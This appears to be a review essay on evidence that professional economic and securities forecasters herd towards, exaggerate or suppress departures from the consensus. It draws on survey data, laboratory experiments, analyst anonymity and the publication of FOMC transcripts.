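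The same profession seems to herd when it recommends buying or selling shares. Welch (2000), in *Herding among security analysts*, found that an analyst's recommendation influenced those of the next two analysts. He traced this to new information in the latest revisions, so the later analysts may simply have been learning. But the consensus influenced analysts just as strongly when it was wrong about future share prices as when it was right, which suggests that they followed it without much information. An analyst may be willing to publish an unusual earnings forecast but reluctant to be the only one telling clients to sell.

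Among economists, the clearest evidence of publicity seeking comes from Japan. Ashiya (2009), in *Strategic Bias and Professional Affiliations of Macroeconomic Forecasters*, tested the theory of Laster and colleagues that forecasters give up some accuracy to attract attention. He examined 26 years of annual growth forecasts from 53 institutions, published in a business magazine, and sorted the institutions by how much they gained from publicity. Research institutes gained the most, while trading companies gained the least because they made forecasts for their own planning.

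The research institutes' forecasts were the furthest from the average, and the trading companies' year-ahead forecasts were the closest to it. The trading companies were also significantly more accurate than the rest at that horizon. The research institutes had the largest errors, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their forecasts may have differed for other reasons, such as their choice of models, but the industries rank in the order the publicity theory predicts.

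Ashiya also tested whether forecasters slant their forecasts to suit their employers. Research institutes were more optimistic than banks, securities firms and insurers, which profit from growth and so had more reason to be optimistic. Within each industry, forecasts further from the average were no more accurate, and overall they were less accurate. Clement and Tse found the opposite among company analysts. The difference makes sense if analysts who stray from the consensus often have information that others lack and economists who stray usually don't.

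### Underuse of public information

In *Biased Surveys*, Gemmi and Valchev (2023) make the most detailed case that forecasters exaggerate. They argue that forecasters who want to be both accurate and different from everyone else would produce the familiar puzzle in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, where the consensus underreacts to news but individuals overreact.

In their model, a forecaster loses points for the squared error of her forecast and gains some for its squared distance from the average forecast. Suppose economists expected growth of 2%, a new official release points to 5%, and each economist also has private evidence. Anna's points to 8% and Ben's to 2%. If all three sources are equally reliable, Anna's honest forecast is 5% and Ben's is 3%. If distance from the average counts half as much as accuracy, Anna publishes 5.75% and Ben publishes 2.75%. Both raise the weight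 on their private evidence from a third to a half and lower the weight on the official release to a quarter, because everyone else has seen the release too.

The exaggeration makes individual forecasts less accurate but the consensus more accurate. If growth will be 8% and private evidence centres on 8%, the average honest forecast is 5% and the average published forecast is 5.75%. Exaggeration partly corrects the conservatism of an honest consensus, and the noise it adds to each forecast averages out.

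This gave Gemmi and Valchev a way to test for exaggeration. Each forecaster can see the previous quarter's consensus before she answers the next survey. If she has made full use of it, it should not help predict her error. Gemmi and Valchev measured how far the old consensus lay from her old forecast, allowing for how much she had since revised that forecast. For real growth three quarters ahead, if the old consensus was one point above her old forecast, growth came in on average 0.57 points above her new one. She should have moved further towards the consensus than she did. The same was true on average for all 15 economic series they examined.

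They then ran the test on forecasts by the staff of the US Federal Reserve. The staff prepare these for internal policy meetings, and the bank releases them only after five years, so they have little to gain from standing out. The table compares the results for some of the series. Zero means forecasters made full use of the old consensus, and a positive number means they gave it too little weight.

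| Series | Survey of Professional Forecasters | Federal Reserve staff |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| Real GDP | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| Industrial production | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Housing starts | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.44 | −0.10 |
| Consumer prices | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| State and local government spending | 0.93 | 0.38 |

For most series, the staff forecasts don't show the bias found in the survey. The exceptions are consumer prices and government spending, where the staff also gave the consensus too little weight. The estimates for the staff are less precise than the survey's because they come from a single forecaster. For real GDP, the most closely watched series, the margin of error runs from below zero to about 0.57, the survey's figure, so the staff and the survey might not differ.

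Gemmi and Valchev also used their model to estimate what the forecasters believed. They concluded that true disagreement was 20–80% lower than disagreement in the survey. For real growth, the dispersion of true beliefs was 44% of the published dispersion. Their measure appears to be a variance, so the typical gap between two forecasters' beliefs would be about a third smaller than the gap between their published forecasts. If they are right, the economists published forecasts more extreme than their beliefs instead of suppressing extreme views.

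The journal version, Gemmi and Valchev (2026), in *Biased surveys*, keeps the main findings and adds further tests that support the model.

### Noise and overconfidence

The weak point in this argument is that random errors would produce the same pattern. If an economist's forecast is too high by accident, it will tend to lie above both the consensus and the outcome, so moving it towards the consensus would have improved it. A researcher would then conclude that the economist had given the consensus too little weight. Gemmi and Valchev acknowledge a related criticism by Juodis and Kučinskas, who found a great deal of individual noise in the survey, but respond that their results hold when they discard outliers more aggressively. Discarding outliers removes typing errors and wild guesses, but it doesn't remove smaller errors, such as a forecast that is half a point off.

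The estimates for individual series suggest that noise is a serious alternative explanation. In the model, the desire to stand out is strongest for state and local government spending, where the estimated dispersion of true beliefs is only 2% of the published dispersion. The desire is much weaker for real growth, which newspapers report. Economists who wanted attention would surely try harder to stand out on real growth. Careless forecasting of obscure series seems a more natural explanation, and central bank staff would have reason to be less careless.

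Overconfidence is another possible explanation, and it would mean that these economists are publishing what they believe. An economist who overrates her own evidence will give too little weight to everyone else's. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025) favour this account in *Overconfidence in private information explains biases in professional forecasts*. Fisher, Melosi and Rast (2025) found that the survey's forecasters overreact to news about long-run inflation and make errors that persist for years. They too attribute part of this to overconfidence in private information.

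Gemmi and Valchev find that forecasters neglect the earlier consensus forecast more than the latest official figure for the series they are forecasting. Simple overconfidence does not obviously explain this difference, but a forecaster who wants to differ from her colleagues would especially avoid the consensus, because it reveals what they think. However, forecasters may also neglect the consensus because they consider it out of date or never look at it.

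Broer and Kohlhas had earlier found that forecasters gave the consensus too little weight for some series and too much for others. Gemmi and Valchev attribute this to a flaw in the test, which didn't subtract each forecaster's previous forecast. Their correction removes the mixed results, but it doesn't rule out noise. Clements's results also don't support general herding in the survey, but it is still unclear whether the survey shows deliberate exaggeration.

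### An anonymous survey with public answers

Gemmi and Valchev argue that the Survey of Professional Forecasters can reflect forecasters' desire for attention even though it is anonymous, because respondents submit the numbers they publish elsewhere. They cite direct evidence from the European Central Bank, which asked participants in its own anonymous survey whether they prepared a new forecast for it or submitted their latest available one. More than 90% said in 2008 that they submitted their latest forecast, and more than 80% said so in 2013.

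Preparing a second forecast for the anonymous survey takes time, and an economist who submitted a different number might worry that the survey's editor would notice. The forecasts also suggest that anonymity makes little difference, since the consensus underreacts and individuals overreact in much the same way in the *Blue Chip* survey, which prints forecasters' names.

This makes the survey a poor test of the effects of anonymity, although its probability questions may be less affected. Few economists publish a full set of probabilities for growth elsewhere, so they often have no public answer to copy. They still have to keep these probabilities consistent with the single growth forecast they submit in the same survey.

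### Forecasters near the consensus

Other evidence suggests that economists prefer to keep their forecasts close to one another's. Döpke, Fritsche and Waldhof (2017), in *Theories, techniques and the formation of German business cycle forecasts*, surveyed 82 people who forecast the German economy. More said their institution stayed close to the consensus than said it tried to depart from it. Döpke and colleagues interpret this as aversion to reputational risk.

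The preference for staying close to the consensus was stronger in public institutions, where average agreement was 3.0, than in private ones, where it was 2.1 (higher numbers mean stronger agreement), though neither figure is very high. When Döpke and colleagues asked whether the institution treated overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, the averages were 4.0 in public institutions and 3.6 in private ones. The gap between public and private institutions fits the publicity theory, since private forecasters probably gain more from attention. *Strategic bias and popularity effect in the prediction of economic surprises* (Félix, Kräussl and Stork, 2021) describes the same mixture of motives, in which pay for accuracy and publicity encourages forecasters both to stick to the median and to make bold calls.

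Self-reports like these have limits. Almost none of the German forecasters agreed that forecasters make errors on purpose or to please a client, but few would probably say so even if it were true. On a less sensitive question, a very large majority said that their institution's forecast is a consensus within the forecasting team. An economist may therefore share an extreme view with her colleagues without fear, yet outsiders may never see it because the published forecast leaves it out.

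Hack, Pavlova and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Determinants of Professional Forecasting*, have designed a more direct test, also with forecasts of German growth. They tell a randomly chosen group of forecasters what share of the others previously gave a lower forecast than theirs. If those forecasters then move towards or away from the crowd more than the rest do, the information must be the cause.

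Forecasters also hesitate to change a forecast they already published. Barcelona School of Economics' *The Hidden Beliefs of Professional Forecasters* describes research by Isaac Baley and Javier Turén on monthly forecasts of American inflation that Bloomberg collected from 2010 to 2019. Forecasters left their forecasts unchanged 58% of the time, although new data arrived every month. When they revised, they tended to move towards the consensus. A forecast half a percentage point above it was 20% more likely to go down.

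Baley and Turén explain this with a model in which revising carries a penalty and forecasters want to stay near their peers. Forecasters who revise often can look indecisive, and they have to justify each change to supervisors or clients. In one example, a forecaster who has published 2% comes to believe that inflation will be 2.5% but expects the consensus to be 1.5%, so she leaves her forecast at 2%. This is a small case of suppression, because her published forecast is less extreme than her belief. In the model, a forecaster's beliefs change smoothly while her published forecasts stay the same for months and then jump.

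Forecasters try to stay close to the consensus in Baley and Turén's model and to differ from it in Gemmi and Valchev's, but the patterns behind the two models are less contradictory than this suggests. A forecaster who exaggerated or made a mistake last month will usually move back towards the consensus this month, even if she has no wish to conform. She may also have learned something from her colleagues' forecasts. A tendency to return to the consensus is therefore weak evidence of herding.

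### Routine numbers and rare disasters

All these studies concern modest disagreements, which differ in kind from predicting a depression. In the data that Gemmi and Valchev used, forecasts of real growth had an average standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points. An economist who shades or exaggerates her forecast in such a survey changes it by a fraction of a point.

The usual methods also tend to exclude people who might have made extreme forecasts. Like earlier researchers, Gemmi and Valchev discarded any forecast more than five interquartile ranges (the spread of the middle half of the forecasts) from the median. This is a sensible way to remove errors, but it would also remove a sincere prediction of catastrophe if the other forecasts were close together. They kept only forecasters who had answered at least ten times. Ashiya dropped institutions that had taken part in fewer than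 ten surveys, and Marcelino required three years of forecasts. An analyst whose career ended because of one extreme forecast in her second year would not appear in Marcelino's results. Döpke and colleagues surveyed only people who forecast regularly, which excluded some of those who had won credit for foreseeing the financial crisis.

Few working forecasters have faced the choice. Half of the German forecasters who responded had ten years' experience or less in 2017, so many of them had never been forecasting at the start of a deep recession.

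The forecasts in these studies are also nearly all single numbers, so they can't show how likely an economist thought a crash was. The incentives for stating such a probability may differ. An unusual growth forecast may win publicity by turning out to be the closest of its year, but a stated 10% chance of a crash can't win publicity that way. Economists could therefore exaggerate their growth forecasts every year and still keep quiet about a disaster they thought possible.

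## Experiments on forecasters and the people who judge them

Career records show which analysts lost their jobs, but not why. In an experiment, researchers can keep a forecast's accuracy fixed and change only how certain it sounds or how far it lies from other forecasts. Most of these experiments use students or members of the public, so we know more about how audiences judge forecasters than about how forecasters respond to being judged.

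### Uncertain advice and hesitant advisers

Many experts believe that their clients want a definite answer. In Sex, Drugs and Economics' *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a researcher who prepares population projections for local councils observes that planners usually want one number for each year. Experts with such clients have a reason to leave out tail scenarios, because "growth will be 4%" sounds more definite than "probably about 4%, with an 8% chance of a boom". Keren and Teigen's *Why is p = .90 better than p = .70?* (2001) supported the experts' belief, arguing that ordinary people prefer predictions close to certainty and care less about calibration.

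Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants to test the belief, and reported them in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018). In the first six, people read advice based on betting odds, then predicted basketball or baseball games and earned more if they were right. Gaertig and Simmons varied how certain the advice was and, separately, how confident the adviser sounded.

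Participants marked down advisers who began with "I am not sure but", though they generally did not mark down advice for being uncertain. They rated "there is a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs will win" above "the Chicago Cubs will win", and they rated ranges no worse than single numbers. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, the only uncertain advice they marked down was advice that used the word "probably". In a later study, participants chose between two advisers, one of whom gave a flat prediction and the other an approximate probability. They chose the second adviser 82.4% of the time when he was the one giving the probability, but only 16.2% of the time when he was the one giving the flat prediction.

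People also act on uncertain advice. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) ran 12 more studies, in which 17,615 participants made their own forecasts and then saw another forecast, usually from a statistical model. Some saw only a best guess, such as 45 points in a football game. Others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of 30 to 60 points. In all but one study, those who saw a range were at least slightly more likely to follow the forecast. One study asked about deaths from COVID-19, so the result isn't confined to sport.

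These experiments are evidence against the excuse that audiences won't tolerate a range. They are weaker evidence about extreme forecasts, because no participant had to decide whether to trust an adviser who contradicted every other expert. They also don't refute Keren and Teigen, because participants in the 2018 laboratory study liked uncertain advice more when it came with a higher probability. People may therefore dislike false certainty and still prefer 90% to 70%. That preference could hurt an expert who warns of a tail scenario. "A 10% chance of a depression" and "a 90% chance of no depression" are the same forecast, but the second has the larger number and sounds reassuring.

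Confidence can also backfire if the adviser turns out to be wrong. In experiments with witnesses, Tenney and colleagues (2007) found that an error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it. Gaertig and Simmons cite this work among studies in which people preferred overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones when accuracy was hard to check. Forecasts of rare or distant events are the hardest to check, so a forecaster who is too sure that nothing unusual will happen may keep a good reputation for a long time.

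### Judging a probability by one outcome

If a forecaster is well calibrated, three in ten of the events she gives a 70% chance won't happen. Many people say that she was wrong when one of them doesn't, but a single miss should reduce their trust in her only a little. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that her 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time or only half the time. One miss should lower the reader's estimate of the chance that she is calibrated from 50% to 37.5%, while one hit should raise it to about 58%.

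Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, asked 258 Americans and Canadians to imagine that a financial adviser had told them how likely a stock was to rise substantially. The adviser said "likely", "unlikely", "about a 70% chance" or "about a 20% chance". Participants imagined acting on the forecast, learned whether doing so had made them richer or poorer, and rated how accurate and trustworthy the adviser was and how much credit or blame the adviser deserved.

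The combined credibility score averaged 6.97 when the more probable outcome had occurred and 3.92 when it hadn't. The gap was similar in a second experiment with 601 people, where the averages were 5.50 and 2.61. Participants were mainly judging whether the forecast had seemed to recommend the right decision. Once Collins and Mandel accounted for that, the numerical distance between the stated probability and the outcome had almost no relation to credibility.

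The results for low probabilities are the most relevant to tail scenarios. When the stock rose, advisers who had said "about a 20% chance" kept much more credibility than those who had said "unlikely". When it didn't rise, those who had said "unlikely" were more credible. In the first experiment, the outcome made a large difference to credibility except when the adviser had given a 20% chance. Collins and Mandel explain that "unlikely" clearly advises against buying, while "a 20% chance" draws attention to the possible rise and leaves the advice unclear.

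So an expert may be able to state a modest probability of an extreme event with little effect on her reputation, whether or not the event happens. The evidence for this is limited, since the participants were imagining one missed investment. A government that had closed schools because an expert gave a 20% chance of an epidemic might be less forgiving if none came.

Vague wording can even win forecasters credit that their beliefs don't deserve. In a lecture, Teigen (2025) described asking people about two forecasters. One said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20, and the other said this was "not quite certain". Two thirds thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. But when Teigen told another group that the price had reached $20, two thirds judged the first forecaster to be more right. An expert who wants to protect her reputation can therefore say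 that a disaster is "possible". She will look prescient if it happens, and she has committed herself to almost nothing if it doesn't. Readers of her warning can't tell whether she meant 2% or 40%.

### Lone forecasts that come true

None of these participants knew what other forecasters had said. Zhou (2013), in *Are Accurate Bold Forecasts Better than Accurate Non-Bold Forecasts?*, gave that information to 120 MBA students in Singapore, who acted as investors. Each student saw nine analysts' forecasts of a fictional company's earnings per share, which averaged $0.35, and then learned the actual figure. The student had to judge one analyst, whose forecast was always right. She had forecast $0.40 alone, $0.40 with two others close by, or $0.35 like the consensus, and had published either first or last.

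Zhou asked the students how much they would pay for her advice, on a scale from 0 (much less than for the average analyst's) to 12 (much more).

| Forecast, accurate in every case | Published first | Published last |
|---|---|---|
| Bold, and nobody else close | 7.00 | 7.71 |
| Bold, with two others close | 8.58 | 7.64 |
| Near the consensus | 8.32 | 6.42 |

An analyst who published last gained from being bold, but one who published first and whom nobody followed got less for a correct bold forecast than she would have for a correct ordinary one. Although the students attributed her success more to skill and effort, relative to luck and circumstances, than they did for an early analyst near the consensus, they weren't willing to pay more for her advice. Scharfstein and Stein's theory also predicts that a lone success can look like luck, but the students' explanations don't fit that prediction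 well.

Each group had only about 20 students. The result for early analysts partly surprised Zhou, who had expected bold forecasts with support to beat those near the consensus. Earlier work is also divided. Zhou cites an experiment by Kadous and colleagues (2009) in which investors were less willing to buy reports from bold analysts than from cautious ones after a miss, but more willing after a success. In the career records that Hong, Kubik and Solomon studied, however, accurate bold forecasts didn't significantly help analysts. If bold forecasts do little for an analyst's reputation when they are right but badly damage it when they are wrong, she is safest near the consensus. An analyst who is first to see something unusual has the least protection, because she can't know whether anyone will agree with her.

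### How forecasters respond

A reputational penalty is only one reason to stay close to the consensus. Christoffersen and Stæhr (2019), in *Individual Risk Tolerance and Herding Behaviors in Financial Forecasts*, studied 289 business graduate students who forecast a company's earnings. In the first round, everyone received the same detailed information. Before the second, half of them also saw a consensus forecast. To estimate what each of these students would have forecast without the consensus, Christoffersen and Stæhr compared them with students who had behaved similarly in the first round but hadn't seen it. Researchers working with analysts' published forecasts can't observe what an analyst would have forecast without the consensus.

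Students who rated themselves less willing to take risks made less bold forecasts and stayed closer to the consensus. The relationship was stronger when the company had received bad news. Christoffersen and Stæhr attribute the behaviour partly to an intuitive search for safety in uncertain situations. The students had no analyst's job to lose, so a similar instinct among professionals could be mistaken for fear of a penalty. The instinct could also strengthen that fear, since a cautious person may need less pressure to abandon an unusual forecast. The effect of bad news suggests that cautious forecasters would stay close to the consensus when a warning might be useful.

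*Higher-Order Beliefs Among Professional Stock Market Forecasters* (2009) found strong evidence that the consensus professional forecasters expected influenced their own forecasts. This could reflect herding, but they may also have been giving weight to their colleagues' information.

The German experiment that tells some forecasters how many of their colleagues had given lower forecasts should help to separate these motives. Hack, Pavlova and Rostam-Afschar (*Frictions in Forecasting*, 2025) planned to run it from 3 to 10 November 2025 in the monthly survey of financial market experts by ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim. All participants see their own previous forecast and the consensus, and give a growth forecast before and after receiving the information.

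Because both groups know the consensus, a forecaster who gets the extra information mainly learns how unusual her forecast was. A move towards the crowd would suggest that she dislikes standing out, but she might also be moving because her rank gave her some idea of how widely opinions are spread.

Hack and colleagues expected 120 to 150 participants. With about 65 in each group, a simple comparison of averages would reliably detect only differences of around half a standard deviation or more, though using the forecasts collected beforehand should make smaller effects detectable. They also invited other researchers to predict the result, in a survey that closed in February 2026. They do not appear to have published the result by early December 2026, and the trial registry gives November 2027 as the end date. Until they do, there is little experimental evidence on how professionals respond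 when their forecast differs from everyone else's.

### When a penalty is deserved

Audiences may be right to distrust extreme forecasters. Denrell and Fang found that economists who correctly predicted extreme outcomes tended to be worse forecasters overall, because people who overreact to their evidence make extreme predictions much more often.

The growth example shows how large the effect can be. Growth averages 2% with a standard deviation of 2 points, so it exceeds 6% in only about one year in 44. Growth above 6% counts as a boom, and a forecaster predicts a boom if she publishes 6% or more. The first two forecasters in the table each have a private signal with a typical error of 2 points. The first combines her signal with public information in the right proportions, while the second publishes the signal itself. The third also weighs her evidence properly, but her signal has a typical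 error of only 1 point.

| Forecaster | Average squared error | Share of booms she predicts | Share of her boom predictions that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evidence, weighed properly | 2.0 | 6% | 61% |
| Ordinary evidence, taken at face value | 4.0 | 63% | 18% |
| Better evidence, weighed properly | 0.8 | 40% | 72% |

The forecaster who takes her evidence at face value correctly predicts ten times as many booms as the one who weighs the same evidence properly, although her average squared error is twice as large. Even if only one forecaster in ten takes the evidence at face value and the rest weigh it properly, that tenth will make just over half of the correct boom predictions. People who look for someone who predicted a boom after it happens see her success and forget that four in five of her boom predictions failed.

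This suspicion is unfair to the third forecaster, because she predicts booms often as a result of knowing more, and she is the most accurate of the three. A correct extreme forecast should therefore lower our opinion of someone if forecasters differ mainly in how much they overreact, and raise it if they differ mainly in what they know. This may be why boldness was associated with accuracy among Clement and Tse's company analysts but not among Ashiya's economists.

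German stock market forecasters seem to be closer to Ashiya's economists. *Forecaster Overconfidence and Market Survey Performance* (2019) used the ZEW panel and found that weak forecasters tended to give extreme forecasts and ranges that more often missed the outcome. Moderate filters based on recent accuracy somewhat improved the survey's predictions. An audience that can see track records can apply similar filters, and then has less reason to judge accuracy by boldness. This makes it harder to justify the job losses among bold young analysts, which their accuracy didn't explain.

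Denrell and Fang's finding also gives no reason to penalise the first forecaster in the table if she publishes a forecast of 4% and adds that there is an 8% chance of a boom, because she hasn't predicted a boom.

### Fame and accuracy

Some audiences do not penalise extreme forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts the media sought out most tended to be more overconfident and less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues. Experts who explained the world through one big idea also did worse than those who drew on many.

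Tetlock's comparison can't show why fame and overconfidence are correlated. Producers may choose confident guests, or experts may become more confident after years of being treated as authorities. Either way, poor accuracy evidently didn't end their media appearances. This fits the publicity model, in which a forecaster can profit from a striking forecast that will probably be wrong.

The same expert may therefore have reason to exaggerate on television and hold back in front of an employer. But a confident forecast isn't necessarily far from the consensus. A commentator who is certain that the economy will collapse makes an extreme forecast, while one who is certain that it won't may only be overstating the conventional view. Both may be good television guests, but neither allows for a 10% chance of collapse.

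## What changes when forecasters' names are hidden or exposed

If experts adjust their forecasts to suit an audience, their forecasts should change when a new rule suddenly hides or exposes their names. The same people are still forecasting the same things with the same information, so an abrupt change in their forecasts probably doesn't reflect a change in their beliefs. Comparing forecasts before and after such a rule is usually the most direct test available, because private letters that contradict public forecasts are scarce. Researchers can't run this test with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, because its anonymous respondents often seem to submit numbers they have already published.

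Other things may change at the same time as the rule, so researchers also need a comparison group that the rule didn't affect. Suppose analysts' forecasts are 5% too high on average before some analysts become anonymous. Afterwards, the anonymous analysts' forecasts are 2% too high and the named analysts' 4%. Something other than anonymity presumably lowered everyone's forecasts by 1 point, which leaves 2 points as the effect of anonymity. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

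### Analysts whose names disappeared

Thomson Reuters, a financial data company, stopped naming the analysts behind earnings forecasts from 88 brokerage houses on its Eikon platform. In *Anonymous Forecasts*, Lin and three colleagues compared these analysts with others who were still named. The anonymous analysts' forecasts became less optimistic and more accurate. The effects were stronger for analysts who were hard to identify from other sources, as expected if anonymity was the cause.

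Lin and colleagues concluded that anonymous analysts were under less pressure from their employers to please clients. This fits Hong and Kubik's finding that optimistic analysts got better jobs. But the effects of anonymity were stronger at brokerage houses that had no investment banking relationship with the company, although one might expect the most pressure where a house has a banking client to lose. Perhaps houses with such clients press their analysts even when forecasts are anonymous.

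A later abstract, which Xiamen University (2023) published for a lecture by co-author Qiang Cheng, gives a different explanation. Accuracy again improved, but the analysts also issued bolder stock recommendations and target prices (forecasts of share prices). The abstract attributes these results to a "visibility-enhancing hypothesis", presumably that analysts who had lost attention tried to win it back. Lin (2026) lists the paper as forthcoming in the *Review of Accounting Studies*.

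Analysts' bolder recommendations may reflect a search for publicity rather than relief from reputational penalties. Thomson Reuters hid the names on earnings forecasts. It also announced that it had hidden the identities of 88 brokers in the I/B/E/S research database, but *Good-Bye I/B/E/S (or Not?)* (Law, 2023) found that this change had very little effect on the file of stock recommendations. If recommendations on Eikon also kept their names, analysts became bolder in the work that clients could still trace to them.

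Neither abstract reports whether the earnings forecasts moved further from the consensus. The later one mentions that analysts "broaden their forecast range", which could mean either more varied numbers or more kinds of forecast. Forecasts can become less optimistic without moving further from the consensus. Suppose analysts privately expect a company to earn between $0.80 and $1.00 a share, and each adds 5 cents to please its managers. If anonymity removes the extra 5 cents, the forecasts become less optimistic and on average more accurate, but the consensus also falls by 5 cents, so they are no further from it. If only the most pessimistic analysts had been adding something, anonymity would also make the forecasts more spread out, which would be evidence that analysts had been suppressing extreme forecasts.

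Optimism and boldness can fall together. In *Do Corporate Disclosures Constrain Strategic Analyst Behavior?*, Chang, Ljungqvist and Tseng studied a randomly assigned change in how quickly and cheaply investors could obtain companies' mandatory disclosures. American analysts' forecasts became less optimistic and more accurate, but also less bold. The change did not involve hiding or exposing analysts' names, but the result shows why the Thomson Reuters study is not enough to infer bolder earnings forecasts.

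### Who became anonymous, and to whom

Thomson Reuters did not choose the 88 houses at random. Under its 2018 *Product Change Notification* for I/B/E/S, brokers in a "PreApproval" category became anonymous, while "Open Access" brokers stayed named. The labels suggest that the anonymous houses already restricted who could see their forecasts. UBS changed its own access policy, and its detailed forecasts disappeared from the database. Difference-in-differences accounts for lasting differences between the two kinds of house, but the estimated effect of anonymity would include the effect of anything else that changed at the anonymous houses around the same time.

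The timing of the switch to anonymity is also uncertain. Law found that anonymous forecasts began spreading through I/B/E/S in January 2017, well before the announced date of October 2018. A researcher who relied on the announced date would count many anonymous forecasts as named, which would tend to hide any effect. Most of the anonymous forecasts concerned companies outside the United States. At the peak in August 2021, about 21% of annual earnings forecasts for those companies were anonymous, against 1% for American companies.

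Outsiders could also work out many of the names, since Law identified the analysts behind about 56% of the anonymous forecasts by matching them with the recommendations file. An analyst's employer and the clients who received her reports directly knew who she was anyway. The policy therefore hid her mainly from strangers, so the study provides little evidence about penalties from people who already know the forecaster.

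### A committee discovers its transcripts

The best-known case of exposure is the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. Its 19 members are the seven governors in Washington and the presidents of the 12 regional Federal Reserve banks. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The Federal Reserve agreed to publish them, and members soon assumed that everything they said would become public after five years.

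Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Members hadn't chosen the change and most hadn't expected it, so self-selection is less of a problem than with the brokerage houses.

Votes are a poor guide to what members thought, because the committee under Greenspan had a strong norm of consensus and usually voted almost unanimously. Ellen Meade (2005) read the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 and recorded whether each member agreed with Greenspan's proposal or argued for a higher or lower rate. She found much more disagreement in the discussion than in the votes.

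Meade and Stasavage (2008) used this record to compare the meetings before and after the discovery. They found that members voiced less dissent once they knew about the transcripts, and interpreted this as conformity, according to *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026). But members may also have had less to argue about, since the earlier years included a recession and the economy grew steadily in the later ones.

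### Measuring conformity and preparation

*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) addresses this problem by comparing members with different amounts of experience. Everyone at a meeting faces the same economy, but newcomers have more reason to worry about their reputations because outsiders know less about them. Publication should therefore affect newcomers most. It might make them conform, or it might make them work harder, since good work helps their reputations more when more people can see it. Economists call the second possibility the discipline effect.

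Hansen and colleagues analysed two parts of each meeting separately. Members first gave views of the economy that they had spent weeks preparing. They then discussed policy and had to react to one another and to Greenspan, who usually stated his proposal at the start.

The simplest measures were counts of words, statements, questions and numbers. To measure content, Hansen and colleagues used a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that often occur together and estimates how much of each speech belongs to each group. The 40 groups, or topics, included recognisable subjects such as inflation and trade. Hansen and colleagues picked the topics that best predicted dissent in Meade's record and used them to estimate the probability that a member was agreeing with Greenspan. They also measured how closely each member's mix of topics matched the committee's average.

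After November 1993, the average member spoke 30% more words in the policy discussion but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions, so there were more speeches and less conversation. In the economic discussion, members quoted 53% more numbers. However, the estimated probability of agreeing with Greenspan hardly changed on average, so this measure doesn't show the general fall in dissent that Meade and Stasavage found.

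The table shows how newcomers changed relative to colleagues with 20 more years in the Federal Reserve system. Each figure is a percentage of the committee's average before the discovery.

| Measure | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers quoted | +48% | +78% |
| Time spent on data topics | +24% | +6% (not significant) |
| Statements made | −6% (not significant) | −34% |
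| Questions asked | −3% (not significant) | −52% |
| Similarity to the committee's topics | −7% | +5.5% |
| Estimated probability of agreeing with Greenspan | not measured | +3.5% |

Newcomers seem to have come better prepared and raised a wider range of subjects when describing the economy, but they participated less and made remarks more like everyone else's when responding to the chairman.

The change in the last row is about 3 percentage points on an average that was probably a little above 80%, so the estimated probability of dissent fell by roughly a sixth. This is the least secure result in the table. It was similar in size but lost statistical significance when Hansen and colleagues used 70 topics, the number that fitted the transcripts best. When they used Meade's hand-coded record of dissent instead of the estimated probabilities, newcomers still appeared to dissent less, but the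 difference was not significant. The fall in questions is better supported, but a newcomer who reads from a script may ask fewer questions without hiding any disagreement.

Some of the evidence for preparation is also weaker than it looks. When Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis with an imaginary change in October 1990, newcomers' use of numbers in the economic discussion appeared to rise by 47.5%, almost exactly as much as after the real change. That estimate came from a smaller sample and was not significant, but it shows that the measure is noisy. In the policy discussion, newcomers' use of numbers appeared to fall by 27% after the imaginary change, so the real increase of 78% is better evidence.

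### Which effect was larger

Hansen and colleagues weighed preparation against conformity by measuring how much committee members influenced one another. A member counted as influential if other members later took up her mix of topics, and more so if those members were influential themselves. After the discovery, newcomers' influence on the committee's next meeting rose by 0.8% to 5.5% relative to veterans', depending on how the researchers measured similarity between speeches. Their influence on Greenspan rose by 1.6% to 12.4%. Hansen and colleagues concluded that newcomers' extra preparation had added more information than their conformity removed.

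However, newcomers can appear influential without adding information, since one who has learned to talk about whatever interests the chairman will also seem to predict what he talks about next. Part of their apparent influence on the next meeting may be conformity, because those results are based on the policy discussion, where newcomers had begun to sound more like their colleagues. Influence within a single meeting is less open to this objection because it starts from the economic discussion, where newcomers had become more distinctive. It also rose, by 1.8% to 6.7% for the committee as a whole, but the evidence that it rose for Greenspan was weak.

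Iaryczower and colleagues studied how publication affected the quality of members' advice. In their model, members recommend looser or tighter policy based on private evidence and personal leanings, and want outsiders to see them as experts. They fitted the model to deliberations from 1970 to 2008 and estimated that publication made members more likely to recommend the right policy overall, though advice improved in recessions and got worse in booms.

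The main reason in their model is that members hide their biases. A member who usually favours high interest rates may object less often when the public can read her objections, and the committee loses little if those objections reflected her preferences more than her evidence. A fall in dissent therefore does not necessarily mean that members are suppressing their forecasts. Two members can expect the same inflation and still disagree about interest rates, so a member who stops dissenting may be hiding a preference while her forecast stays the same.

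The two studies disagree about who conformed. Iaryczower and colleagues found that, on average, publication increased strategic conformity among the governors and reduced it among the regional presidents. Hansen and colleagues' results became stronger when they left out every governor except Greenspan. Both could be right, since junior presidents may have become more cautious than senior ones even as presidents overall became less cautious. But it would be unwise to conclude from these transcripts that exposure generally makes experts conform.

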